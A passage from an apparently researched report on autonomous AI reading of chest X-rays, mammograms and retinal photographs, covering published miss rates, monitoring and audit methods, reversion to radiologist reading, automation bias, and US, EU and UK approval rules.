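The Moscow group's other work allows a rough estimate of the real specificity. *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs* (Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues) puts the share of abnormal X-rays in mass screening at 16.7%. *A New Model of Organizing Mass Screening* (Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues, 2023) reports a much lower share in an earlier set of 88,048 X-rays, of which radiologists called 670 (0.8%) abnormal. The software flagged 22,005 X-rays in that set, and 21,399 of them were false positives.

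| Share of the 575,549 X-rays assumed to be abnormal | False positives | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, as in the review | 0 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 16.7% | about 164,000 | 66% | 99.6% |
| 0.8% | about 256,000 | 55% | 91% |

The last two rows assume that the experts found every abnormal X-ray among the cleared ones. The two shares use different definitions of abnormal, so they give only a range. Anywhere in that range, the specificity would be similar to that in most of the other studies in the review. The sensitivity is also less certain than it looked, because 411 misses are few compared with 260,000 supposed cases but many compared with 4,400 real ones. Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy concluded in another paper, *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging*, that such software tends to over-diagnose.

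The 99.95% figure also makes the software look better than it is for a simpler reason. It is based on 290 significant misses among all 575,549 X-rays, including those that a radiologist would read anyway. For a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared, the relevant figure is the error rate among cleared X-rays, which was 1 in 1,088 for significant findings and 1 in 768 for any finding. Both rates are still low.

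### The patients the Moscow software missed

Two experienced radiologists later reviewed all 411 missed cases together with the patients' records (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025, *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*). Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were infiltrates (cloudy areas that may mean pneumonia) and 78 were nodules, 12 of which were more than 10 mm across. For 198 of the 290, the patient's history or earlier images contained information that could have changed the reading.

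One of the patients was a 28-year-old man with a fever and a productive cough. His doctor heard crackling in the lower right lung. The X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across in that area, but the software found nothing.

This patient should never have been in the group for automatic sorting, which was meant for preventive check-ups. Neither should many others, since 161 of the 188 patients with infiltrates had signs of an acute chest infection. Sending everyone with symptoms straight to a radiologist would have removed more than half of the significant misses without changing the software, which is the strongest practical lesson from the Moscow data. The person who orders an X-ray knows whether the patient is ill, so the order form is a good place to keep patients with symptoms out of automatic sorting.

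The Moscow group had also proposed running two programs on every X-ray, which they expected to eliminate all significant errors. When Bazhin and colleagues tried this on the 411 missed cases, the second program caught 130 of them and reduced the significant misses by only a quarter. One program caught more than a third of what the others had missed, while another caught none of the 53 cases it received. The researchers estimate that 15% to 20% fewer X-rays would be cleared if a second program were used.

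### Whether chest X-ray software is ready

The best argument that these devices are ready is that radiologists also miss abnormalities. Danish radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and some X-rays in the UK go unread for a month. Software that clears a patient within minutes and is wrong about once in a thousand times could easily do better.

However, Vasilev and colleagues rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias and the certainty of the whole body of evidence as low, which weakens their conclusion. In the one prospective study besides their own, from a Singapore hospital, 299 of the 5,989 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal, or 1 in 20. Radiologists also read every X-ray in the Moscow study, as Russian law requires, so the reported cost saving of 43.7% must be at least partly calculated rather than measured.

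Nash and colleagues consider similar evidence and want more before the UK allows reporting without a radiologist. They note that studies with sensitivities above 99% had specificities of 28% to 67%, and they want prospective testing in every population and setting where a hospital would use the software. They still think certified products such as Oxipit's could improve UK reporting in the short term, once the law allows autonomous use and it is clear who is responsible for errors.

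The British position fits the evidence better. The studies support the claim that software set to a very sensitive threshold can clear a modest share of X-rays from people without symptoms, with few serious misses. They don't show that it can safely clear 40% or more of X-rays in general, because that average depends on the Indian and Moscow studies and on figures that the reviewers appear to have misread. No study in the review has followed patients whose X-rays no radiologist read.

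### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Vara's software obtained its CE certificate in September 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* cites as support the company's seven years of monitoring its software in use and PRAIM, a prospective study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

In PRAIM, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and could each choose whether to use the software, so the study did not test autonomous reporting. When at least one of them used it, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Because the radiologists decided when to use the software, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment could not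 fully correct for.

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by assigning about 106,000 women at random. Its software, a different product, gave each exam a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it. *The Lancet* published the main results in early 2026. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with standard double reading. These cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds and often mean that the earlier screen missed something. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

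MASAI is the best evidence that software can safely decide how much attention radiologists give a mammogram. But radiologists still read every exam in both studies, so neither can show what happens to women whose mammograms no radiologist reads.

Simulations come closer to answering that question. In the Swedish one described earlier, leaving about half of the mammograms unread would have meant missing six of the 127 cancers that double reading found, or 4.7%. In a newer Norwegian study, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), researchers ran commercial software on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from the national programme. If the software had read every exam first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers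 found at screening.

Giving the Norwegian software the women's earlier scans did not significantly improve its ranking of exams, whereas human readers raise fewer false alarms when they can compare with earlier mammograms. A programme therefore probably can't rely on older images to recover the missing 2.7%.

Whether a 2.7% loss of detected cancers is acceptable depends on the comparison. In PRAIM, double reading without software found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so a 2.7% loss is about 0.15 per 1,000, or one woman in every 6,500 screened. Radiologists who used the software found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, so a programme that gave radiologists the software and also left some mammograms unread could still find more cancers than it does today. It would find fewer than a programme in which radiologists used the software and read every mammogram. Leaving mammograms unread would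 save radiologists' time but miss cancers in a small number of women.

Vara says that German screening sites run more than 250,000 screenings a month on its software. If all those sites left mammograms unread and missed cancers at the rate in the Norwegian study, about 460 women a year would have a missed cancer that two radiologists would have found. That study used other software and another type of mammogram, so Vara's actual figure could be quite different, and PRAIM's headline results are not enough to calculate it.

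Vara's autonomous reporting of mammograms has no record in routine use yet. The company says screening programmes will not adopt it immediately, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that its use depends on national guidelines. Vara will run it with a monitoring system that can return a site to full reading by radiologists. The first programme to adopt it could supply the missing evidence by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms and by following all the women for interval cancers.

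### Why autonomy was easier to accept for eyes

A result that no clinician has checked is easier to accept when the question is narrow, patients who test positive have somewhere to go for follow-up, and an error does little harm before someone corrects it. The retinal device comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this person have more than mild diabetic eye disease? | Is anything at all abnormal? | Is this mammogram clearly free of signs of cancer? |
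| A flagged scan goes to | An eye specialist, if the patient attends | A radiologist | At least one radiologist |
| Next chance to find a missed case | Another test in 12 months | Often none until symptoms appear or worsen | The next screening round, or symptoms |
| What the software replaces | Often no examination | One radiologist's report, sometimes weeks late | Two radiologists in much of Europe |
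| Best evidence on unchecked results | A prospective trial in primary care | Mostly archived X-rays | Simulations |

Because Abràmoff and colleagues asked a narrow question, they could use a single strong reference standard and show which cases the device missed. Chest X-ray researchers cannot do the same because no single test establishes that a chest is normal. They rely on radiologists' opinions, so disagreement over how to classify old scars can move specificity from 55% to 100%. Mammography studies also address a narrow question, but cancer is so rare in screening that researchers need tens of thousands of women to measure what the software misses.

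Follow-up is easier with the two rule-out systems than with the retinal device, because a flagged X-ray or mammogram goes to a radiologist without the patient having to do anything. Patients with a flagged retinal photograph have to travel to an appointment, and in Rwanda almost half of those who got their result immediately did not go.

The harm from an error differs most between eyes and lungs. Moderate eye disease that the device misses will usually still be treatable a year later, when the patient is already due to return. A patient whose lung cancer the software misses has no follow-up appointment and receives a normal X-ray report. A hospital could reduce that harm by restricting autonomous reporting to people without symptoms who have regular check-ups, and by telling them to come back if symptoms appear.

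A device's value also depends on what it replaces. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, as Abràmoff and colleagues point out, so a device that misses 13% of cases can still find many that nobody would have found. The same error rate in breast screening would do serious harm, because the software would replace two radiologists who already look at every image. Good results with retinal photographs are therefore weak evidence that a breast screening programme can do without radiologists reading the mammograms.

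## Overseeing a system whose results no physician reads

Hospitals usually monitor imaging software by comparing its results with those of the radiologist who read the same scan. No radiologist reads the scans that an autonomous system clears, so its operator has to find the errors in other ways.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops individual results, as a radiologist does before signing a report. In the systemic layer, people study results in bulk and change the system when its performance declines. In the compliance layer, someone enforces regulations and contracts. An autonomous system loses most of the real-time layer, so automatic checks have to take over part of that work, and the systemic layer has to be much stronger than it is for software that assists a physician.

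### Checking the scan before the model runs

The simplest control is to keep unsuitable scans away from the model. Software can check that each scan fits the system's intended use, including the body part, the view, the patient's age, the number of images, and the imaging machine and its software version. It should refuse a scan that fails any check and pass it to a clinician with the reason. It should also check the order form for symptoms, since sending patients with symptoms straight to a radiologist would have avoided more than half of the Moscow software's significant misses.

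Staff have to know which scans the system does not assess. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for UK hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital uses AI to move urgent head CTs to the top of the reading list. The tool is not approved for children, so it does not prioritise a child's brain haemorrhage. The radiographer notices the bleeding but tells nobody, assuming that the software will flag it, and the diagnosis comes several hours late. The hospital responds by moving every child's head CT to the top of the list. With an autonomous system, a scan that the software does not assess could wait much longer if no one is due to read it.

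Scans can also get lost between the scanner and the model. In a letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) warns that scanners, protocols and the names of image series change constantly, and asks hospitals to track failed routing and processing as well as accuracy. A simple safeguard is to check each day that the number of scans taken equals the total number of results, refusals and abstentions, and to have someone look for any missing scans.

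### Deciding when the system may answer

A scan that passes the input checks may still fall in the abstention band and go to a clinician. The operator also has to decide whether the system is good enough to diagnose without a clinician at this site.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, propose a rule for deciding when a model can answer without a clinician. They tested a small language model that takes a patient's history, orders tests and names a diagnosis. On a set of local cases, they set a threshold that selected the half with the strongest evidence. If the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's accuracy on that half was at least 95%, the model could answer those cases alone. If not, they ran the model five times per case and applied the same test. If that also failed,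 every case went to a clinician.

For common acute illnesses, the model was right in 98.9% of the cases it handled, so it passed on a single run. It failed on a set of cases from many specialties, where its accuracy over all cases was 48%, and on patient records with missing imaging. The model's stated confidence was a poor basis for the threshold because it was either 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so the threshold fell within a large group of cases with the same confidence.

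The cases were consultations rather than scans, but the principle transfers well. Human review is the default, and cases skip it only where the system has performed well enough. The 95% target does not transfer, because at 1% prevalence a program that called every scan normal would meet it. A rule-out system in screening might need to be correct on 99.9% of the scans it clears, and the same statistical test would then require about 2,700 cleared scans without an error.

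### Re-reading a sample of cleared scans

Radiologists can look for missed disease most directly by re-reading some of the scans the system cleared. If they re-read 3,000 and find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Detecting a rise in the miss rate is harder than showing that the rate is low. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 misses per 1,000 cleared scans, and radiologists re-read 2,000 of these scans a year. The expected number of misses they find rises from 2 to 4, but they would find 4 or more in about one year in seven even if the rate had not changed. If the hospital acts only when they find at least 5 misses in a year, it will have a false alarm in 5% of years when the rate has not changed, and it will detect a doubling only 37% of the time. To detect a doubling about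 80% of the time, radiologists would have to re-read about 9,000 scans, which takes 150 hours at one minute each.

Checking cleared scans that scored close to the threshold can find many more missed cases than checking cleared scans at random, because missed cases tend to score just below the threshold. Suppose the system clears 100,000 scans, including 100 missed cases, and 60 of the missed cases are among the 10,000 scans that scored closest to the threshold. A random sample of 2,000 from those 10,000 would contain 12 missed cases on average, compared with 2 in a random sample of 2,000 from all the cleared scans.

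| Audit | Misses expected at the usual rate | Misses expected if the rate doubles | Number that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random scans | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 9,000 random scans | 9 | 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| 2,000 scans near the threshold | 12 | 24 | 19 | 4% | 87% |

The last row assumes that misses double both near the threshold and elsewhere. Part of the sample should still be random, to catch badly misread scans with very low scores. A general-purpose model may give most of the cleared scans the same score, which leaves only random sampling.

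Radiologists who re-read scans the software has cleared can also miss cancers. If they miss 17% of cases, as radiologists did in Bernstein and colleagues' data, 3,000 re-reads that find no cancer would rule out only a miss rate above about 1.2 per 1,000. The cancers the software missed are probably harder to spot than average. Radiologists may look less carefully if they know the software has cleared a scan. The hospital can avoid this by mixing the audit scans into the ordinary reading list without marking them.

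Random audits are a poor way to find missed cancers in breast screening. The figures from Norway and Germany in the previous section imply about one missed cancer in every 4,500 mammograms that the software clears. A radiologist who re-read a random sample of 2,000 cleared mammograms would usually find no missed cancers.

### Following patients afterwards

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends auditing AI results against pathology or the patient's final outcome where possible. For mammograms, a programme can use a cancer registry to count how many of the women the software cleared are diagnosed with cancer before their next screen. This check covers all the women cleared instead of a sample, and it does not depend on a second reader spotting what the software missed.

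Counting interval cancers is slow, because they appear over the whole screening interval and the registry then has to record them. The count also includes cancers that nobody could have seen, along with those the software missed. Suppose a programme clears 100,000 women a year and about 160 of them later have an interval cancer, a rate close to those in the MASAI trial. If the software's misses doubled from 22 to 44 per 100,000 women, the count would rise to 182 at most. Chance moves such a count by about 13 in a typical year, so the programme might need two years of data to be confident of the change. Radiologists can make the change easier to detect by reviewing the earlier mammogram of each woman with an interval cancer and counting only the cancers visible on it.

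Other conditions have their own sources of follow-up. A diabetic patient's next annual retinal photograph can show disease that the device missed, and a hospital can search later CT reports and lung cancer records for patients whose chest X-rays the software cleared. The search finds only patients who return to the same health system.

### Signals that change within days

A hospital can count how many scans the system flags each day without knowing which patients are ill. The table shows what the hospital can learn from this count, using the earlier hypothetical system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity at 1% prevalence.

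| Per 10,000 scans | Flagged | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,085 | 5 |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 2,075 | 5 |
| All scores drop (80% sensitivity, 98% specificity) | 278 | 20 |
| Sensitivity alone falls to 75% | 1,065 | 25 |

The number of flags changes sharply when specificity falls or when a new scanner lowers every score. The change in the last row is dangerous because missed cases increase fivefold while the number of flags falls by only 20, which is within ordinary chance variation. This could happen if the software became worse at detecting one type of tumour but otherwise worked as before. The flag count is therefore a good way to detect changes that affect all images, but not reliable for those that affect only images of sick patients.

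Monitoring the distribution of scores gives earlier warning than counting flags, because scores can drift towards the threshold before many scans cross it. DeepHealth, which sells mammography software, tracked the share of mammograms its product called suspicious over a year of use. It compared the two halves of the year using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical, and got 0.015 or less at all three threshold settings. This is the company's own analysis, and a steady share of suspicious mammograms doesn't show that the software kept finding the same share of cancers.

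A control chart shows when a small daily change has lasted too long to be chance. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, tested a type called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To detect a fall, the chart keeps a running total:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + expected value − today's value − allowance)

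The allowance stops small daily fluctuations from building up. A second total tracks rises in the same way, and the alarm goes off when either total passes a set limit.

The researchers, several of whom work at the FDA, ran a mammography model on 100 cancer-free exams a day. After 60 days they applied a noise-reducing filter to the images, as a clinic might after a software change, and the model's specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, about 1.56 times its day-to-day standard deviation. The monitoring method keeps a running total of each day's deviation, in standard deviations, minus an allowance of 0.5, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. After this shift the total grows by about 1.06 a day and passes a limit of 5 on the fifth day. In the simulations the alarm took 4.1 days on average, with a false alarm about once in 990 days. Lowering the limit to 4 cut the average delay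 to 3.1 days but raised the false alarm rate to about one in 285 days.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. When the researchers simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations, the fastest setting took 26 days to detect it and the most cautious took more than 400. They monitored specificity because there were too few cancers to monitor sensitivity. A live autonomous system also lacks a verified set of healthy patients each day, but at low prevalence the share of scans it flags closely approximates its false-positive rate. A fall in that share deserves as much attention as a rise, even though fewer alerts may look like an improvement.

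### Returning a site to human reading

Monitoring protects patients only if it leads to action. The clearest published example of an automatic response is ATMON, the system behind Vara's 2026 certificate for clearing mammograms without a radiologist. Everything known about ATMON comes from Vara, including the descriptions in The Next Web and AuntMinnieEurope.

According to Vara, ATMON monitors each site's decision threshold, cancer detection rate and recall rate, along with changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. When any of these signals leaves its defined limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram. Vara says it has tracked every case since its first clinical use in Germany in 2019. When it received an earlier certificate, for software that acts as a second reader, Vara (2025) described monitoring that links each prediction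 to clinical outcomes. MedTech Dive reports that customers can use ATMON without switching to autonomous reporting.

These signals are sensible, but Vara's announcement gives no numerical limits, false alarm rate, or count of how often a site has crossed a limit. Years of monitoring software that worked alongside radiologists also can't show how well ATMON would detect missed cancers once nobody reads the cleared exams. The cancer detection rate is a slow signal. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 has about 120 cancers a year. If it began to miss a fifth of them, the count would fall by 24 over a full year, about twice the usual chance variation. The hardware and daily signals would have to provide earlier warning.

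Vara compares ATMON to an autopilot that tells the pilots when to take over, but pilots are already in the cockpit, and a screening site may have moved its radiologists to other work. A programme that had cut human reading by 70% would need more than three times as many human readings the day after it returned to full human reading. It therefore needs a standing arrangement for extra readers, such as other sites with spare capacity, and a plan for delayed results. If the return is too disruptive, managers will be tempted to loosen the limits that trigger it.

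Reversion also does not help patients who already have their results. If an alarm comes four days after drift begins and the site clears 70 exams a day, about 280 women will have received normal results from a drifting system. Someone has to re-read those exams. Where a short delay does no harm, as in routine screening, the programme could hold result letters for a week so that most alarms come before the letters go out.

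The American College of Radiology lists the usual steps after a fault: notifying the vendor, running a targeted audit, going back to the earlier version or suspending the software if patients are at risk, and then evaluating the repaired system before restoring it. An autonomous system should be suspended automatically and restored only when a person decides to do so.

### Monitoring against radiologists' reports

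The largest monitoring scheme for imaging AI in the US is Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. It collects the software's results, details of the scans and patients, and the text of radiologists' reports. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that a language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry compares that answer, called "surrogate ground truth", with the software's result. Hospitals can then see how often the two disagree and compare themselves with similar hospitals.

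The ACR lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung and neck fracture. A radiologist normally reports the scan in all of them.

A rule-out system removes the reports that the registry would need to count missed cases. In the invented programme, radiologists would report on the 1,085 flagged scans, so the registry could count the 990 false positives. The 8,915 cleared scans, including the five missed cases, would have no reports. Sensitivity calculated from the available reports would be 95 out of 95, or 100%. With a referral system, there may be no radiologist's report at all, only a specialist's findings for the patients who attend.

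Language models can also misread reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine models checked the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head CTs for brain haemorrhage, to assess a triage tool. The best had an area under the curve of only 0.78. Newer models should do better, but some errors that appear to be the imaging software's will be the language model's. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that an imperfect method can still detect a change over time, provided the hospital applies it consistently.

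Parts of Assess-AI would work for autonomous systems, including its records of equipment, protocols and software versions, and its comparisons between hospitals. If a hospital sends a random sample of cleared scans to a radiologist to report, the registry could use those reports to estimate missed disease, though the limits shown by the audit calculations above would still apply.

### Changes of scanner, patients or model

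A change in the equipment can alter a system's results even if nobody touches the model. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled after a routine upgrade to the mammography machines' software. A threshold set for the new software version brought the rate back down. Staff notice a rise in false alarms quickly, but an upgrade that shifted scores the other way would have led to more missed cancers without that warning.

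The American College of Radiology recommends re-testing after each new version of the model, after changes to equipment or imaging protocols, and after shifts in the patients a site sees, such as when a hospital buys another clinic. After any of these changes, an autonomous system should stop reporting on its own until the site has repeated its local validation.

When a vendor supplies a new version, the site can run it silently beside the old one on the same scans, and a radiologist need only read those on which the two disagree. If the versions agree on 4,850 of 5,000 recent scans, the radiologist reads the other 150 to see which version is more often right. This comparison shows whether the new version is worse, but not how good either is, because it misses scans that both get wrong. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* instead used an external quality assurance scheme to compare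 two versions of one commercial product with a large group of human readers. It found that accuracy could hold steady or improve after an update. The data came from the English screening programme, so the findings may not apply to countries that screen differently.

A provider can change a general-purpose model without notice. A clinic can ask for a contract that fixes the version and can record the version identifier with every result, but it still needs to rerun its stored scans and decide how many changed answers count as a warning. For example, if it resends the same 200 scans every night and about 6 answers usually differ from the reference answers, 14 or more would differ by chance only about once in nine months. Fourteen is therefore a reasonable threshold for stopping the service.

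This nightly test also helps to locate a fault. If the share of flagged patients rises but the model's answers on the stored scans stay the same, the likely cause is the scanner, the image preparation or the patients. If those answers change too, the likely cause is the model or the software that calls it, because the stored scans never change.

### Asking for a human reading

Patients and their doctors sometimes have good reason to doubt a result. A patient may still have the pain that led to the scan, or a family doctor may know something that the order form left out. An autonomous service therefore needs a way for either of them to have a clinician look at the images.

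Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that patients in sub-Saharan Africa often have no route to human review. They discuss tuberculosis software in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and symptom-checking chatbots on mobile phones in Ghana. In the Tanzanian programmes, they write, patients may receive a classification without learning that software made it, what the software's error rate is, or how to ask for a person to check the result. They propose that developers build human override into the system from the start.

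Their evidence is mostly that published documents don't mention the matter. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems, and some clinics may offer a second look informally. Where there is no radiologist, a right to a human reading also means little unless the service pays someone elsewhere to do it. Their proposal is still reasonable, because a patient who doesn't know that software read the scan has no reason to ask for a human reading.

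A result letter could say that software read the scan, name the conditions it checked for, tell the patient which symptoms should prompt a visit, and give a phone number and a deadline for a human reading. Patients who report new symptoms should get a human reading without having to argue for it. If 1% of the 8,915 people cleared in the invented programme asked for one, a radiologist would have about 90 more scans to read. These readings would also be a small audit of a group in which missed disease is probably more common than average, so the operator should record how many overturn the software's result.

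### Whether a physician's check would do better

All these controls are a substitute for a clinician's look at each scan. That look would help more with some errors than with others.

Readers are fairly good at dismissing false alarms. In the lung nodule studies that Alshahrani and Behzad summarise, oversight by radiologists cut false-positive rates by about half. A flag shows the reader where to look, and the reader can compare that area with earlier scans and consider the patient's history.

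Physicians do not always reject a wrong diagnosis from an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But automation bias, defined as dropping a correct judgement after wrong advice from the AI, occurred at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. A time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first judgement did, and less experienced experts relied on it more.

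Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, ran a larger trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong one.

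In 81 of the 93 readings behind that 78%, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 were changes from right to wrong. But the pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they abandoned at least three in ten of their correct answers. Some of those changes might have happened anyway on a second reading. When they could see the AI's answer, the pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings. If that rate held elsewhere, a physician who checked every result would correct about a fifth of the system's errors.

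Both experiments concern tissue under a microscope, where the AI gave a definite answer. Checking scans that software has called normal is probably even harder, because nothing on the image directs the reader's attention and in screening there may be thousands of normal scans for each missed case. The American College of Radiology also notes that fatigue, large numbers of alerts and night work affect how often readers override the software. A better check would have the clinician read the scan and record an opinion before seeing the software's result, but that takes as much time as ordinary reading.

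Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. A doctor who approves several hundred AI results a day without opening the images is in that position. The approvals make the process look supervised and may lead managers to neglect audits that would find more errors.

### How much review a given harm justifies

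Having a clinician read every cleared scan is worthwhile if the harm prevented exceeds the cost of the readings:

Miss rate among cleared scans × share of misses the reader catches × harm of one miss > cost of one reading

If a reader caught every miss, finding one missed case would take as many readings as there are cleared scans per miss. Reading the cleared scans would then be justified only if finding one case were worth that many readings. The table uses results from the previous section.

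| Setting | Cleared scans per miss | Usual harm of a miss | Review that seems justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays at a Singapore hospital | 20 | Ranges from trivial to urgent | A radiologist reads every scan |
| Retinal photographs in US primary care | About 30 | Usually small, if the patient returns in a year | Reminders for the next exam, and a sample of re-reads |
| Preventive chest X-rays in Moscow | About 1,100 | Often an infection, sometimes a possible cancer | Symptomatic patients go to a radiologist, and audits focus on scans near the threshold |
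| Norwegian mammograms (simulated) | About 4,500 | A later cancer diagnosis | Registry follow-up, and audits focused near the threshold |

The retinal device misses disease in a far larger share of the people it clears than the mammography software does, yet it needs less review because most of its misses do little harm within a year. The recommendation for mammograms is the least certain. Two radiologists would each have to read about 4,500 cleared mammograms, or 9,000 readings in total, to find one extra cancer, but screening programmes already pay for those readings because they value early diagnosis highly. The extra reading could also lead to unnecessary recalls. German radiologists recall about 38 of every 1,000 women, which would mean up to 170 recalls from 4,500 mammograms, though the true number would probably be lower because the cleared mammograms are the ones that look most normal.

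The calculation needs a measured miss rate, which usually doesn't exist for a general-purpose model on a clinic's own patients. A clinician should read every scan until the clinic has measured it, and can then read fewer as the evidence builds up. After 300 cleared scans with no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is probably below 1 in 1,000. The count has to start again whenever the model or the scanner changes.

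## Approval rules and responsibility for errors

A clinic can meet every technical condition for issuing autonomous results and still break the law by doing so. Device law determines whether a company may sell the software for a stated purpose, but laws on radiation, mammography and personal data determine whether a hospital may leave a scan unread by a clinician.

| | Before a company sells the software | Before a hospital leaves a scan unread |
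|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA authorisation for that specific use | No general federal ban, but a physician must interpret every mammogram |
| European Union | A CE mark, plus AI Act duties from August 2028 | National radiation and screening rules must allow it, and patients have data protection rights |
| United Kingdom | Approval as a medical device | Unlawful for X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, because a person must sign the report |

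### Scan-reading software under US law

In 2016 Congress took some software that supports doctors' decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the boundary lies. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart trace.
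- It works from medical information, such as laboratory results or a written radiology report.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently.

An autonomous scan reader analyses medical images, so it cannot be exempt from classification as a medical device, whether it uses a dedicated neural network, a chatbot or another method. Even a phone photograph of a mole counts as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

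The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The main change helps software that works from text. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided a professional reviews and finalises it. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, the rules apply. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute says the change makes many uses of language models possible but has little effect on traditional radiology AI.

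Software that advises patients or caregivers is also a device, because it fails the condition on health professionals. The guidance does not mention online services that interpret scans for consumers, but the American College of Radiology concludes that they generally fall under the FDA's authority, which follows from the conditions on images and on professionals. An app that invites people to upload an MRI scan for an opinion is therefore almost certainly a device.

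It is harder to decide whether a general chatbot that accepts scans is legally a device, because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product for. A chatbot company can argue that the medical purpose comes from the user, not the company. The guidance does not settle that argument.

Most manufacturers get a device onto the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it went through De Novo, a procedure for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Later retinal products can cite IDx-DR as their predecessor. An autonomous reader for some other kind of scan, with nothing comparable on the market, would need De Novo or the more demanding premarket approval.

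Authorisation would still not be enough for mammograms, because the FDA's separate rules on mammography quality require a qualified physician to interpret each exam and the report to name that physician. A US clinic could not run Vara's certified mode unless those rules changed.

### Why the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from review

In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let some manufacturers skip 510(k) review for four types of radiology software, including tools that detect, grade or triage abnormalities. A manufacturer with one such product already cleared could have launched others without review if it had a plan to monitor them after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026 after receiving more than 45 comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the petition, as Carey reports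 in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The FDA's main objection was that one clearance is weak evidence about a company's next product. Over several years, the agency had put every application for one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of faults in the performance testing or the results. Many of the applicants already had a product on the market. A company that has learned to collect data and choose a reference standard for one disease may do both badly for another. The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate the companies' monitoring plans.

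Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice any change that made the software less safe, because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. In breast screening, a physician often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy.

With all four types of software in the petition, a radiologist still reads the scan. If a radiologist viewing the image cannot reliably spot a wrong output, a clinic assistant or a patient certainly cannot. The reasoning therefore applies even more strongly to autonomous systems, whose developers should not expect a lighter review.

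The FDA suggested that manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan, which describes in advance the changes they will make and how they will test them. The FDA reviews the plan once instead of reviewing each change. The developer of an autonomous system could use such a plan to adjust the decision threshold for a new scanner.

### Drafted reports that a radiologist still approves

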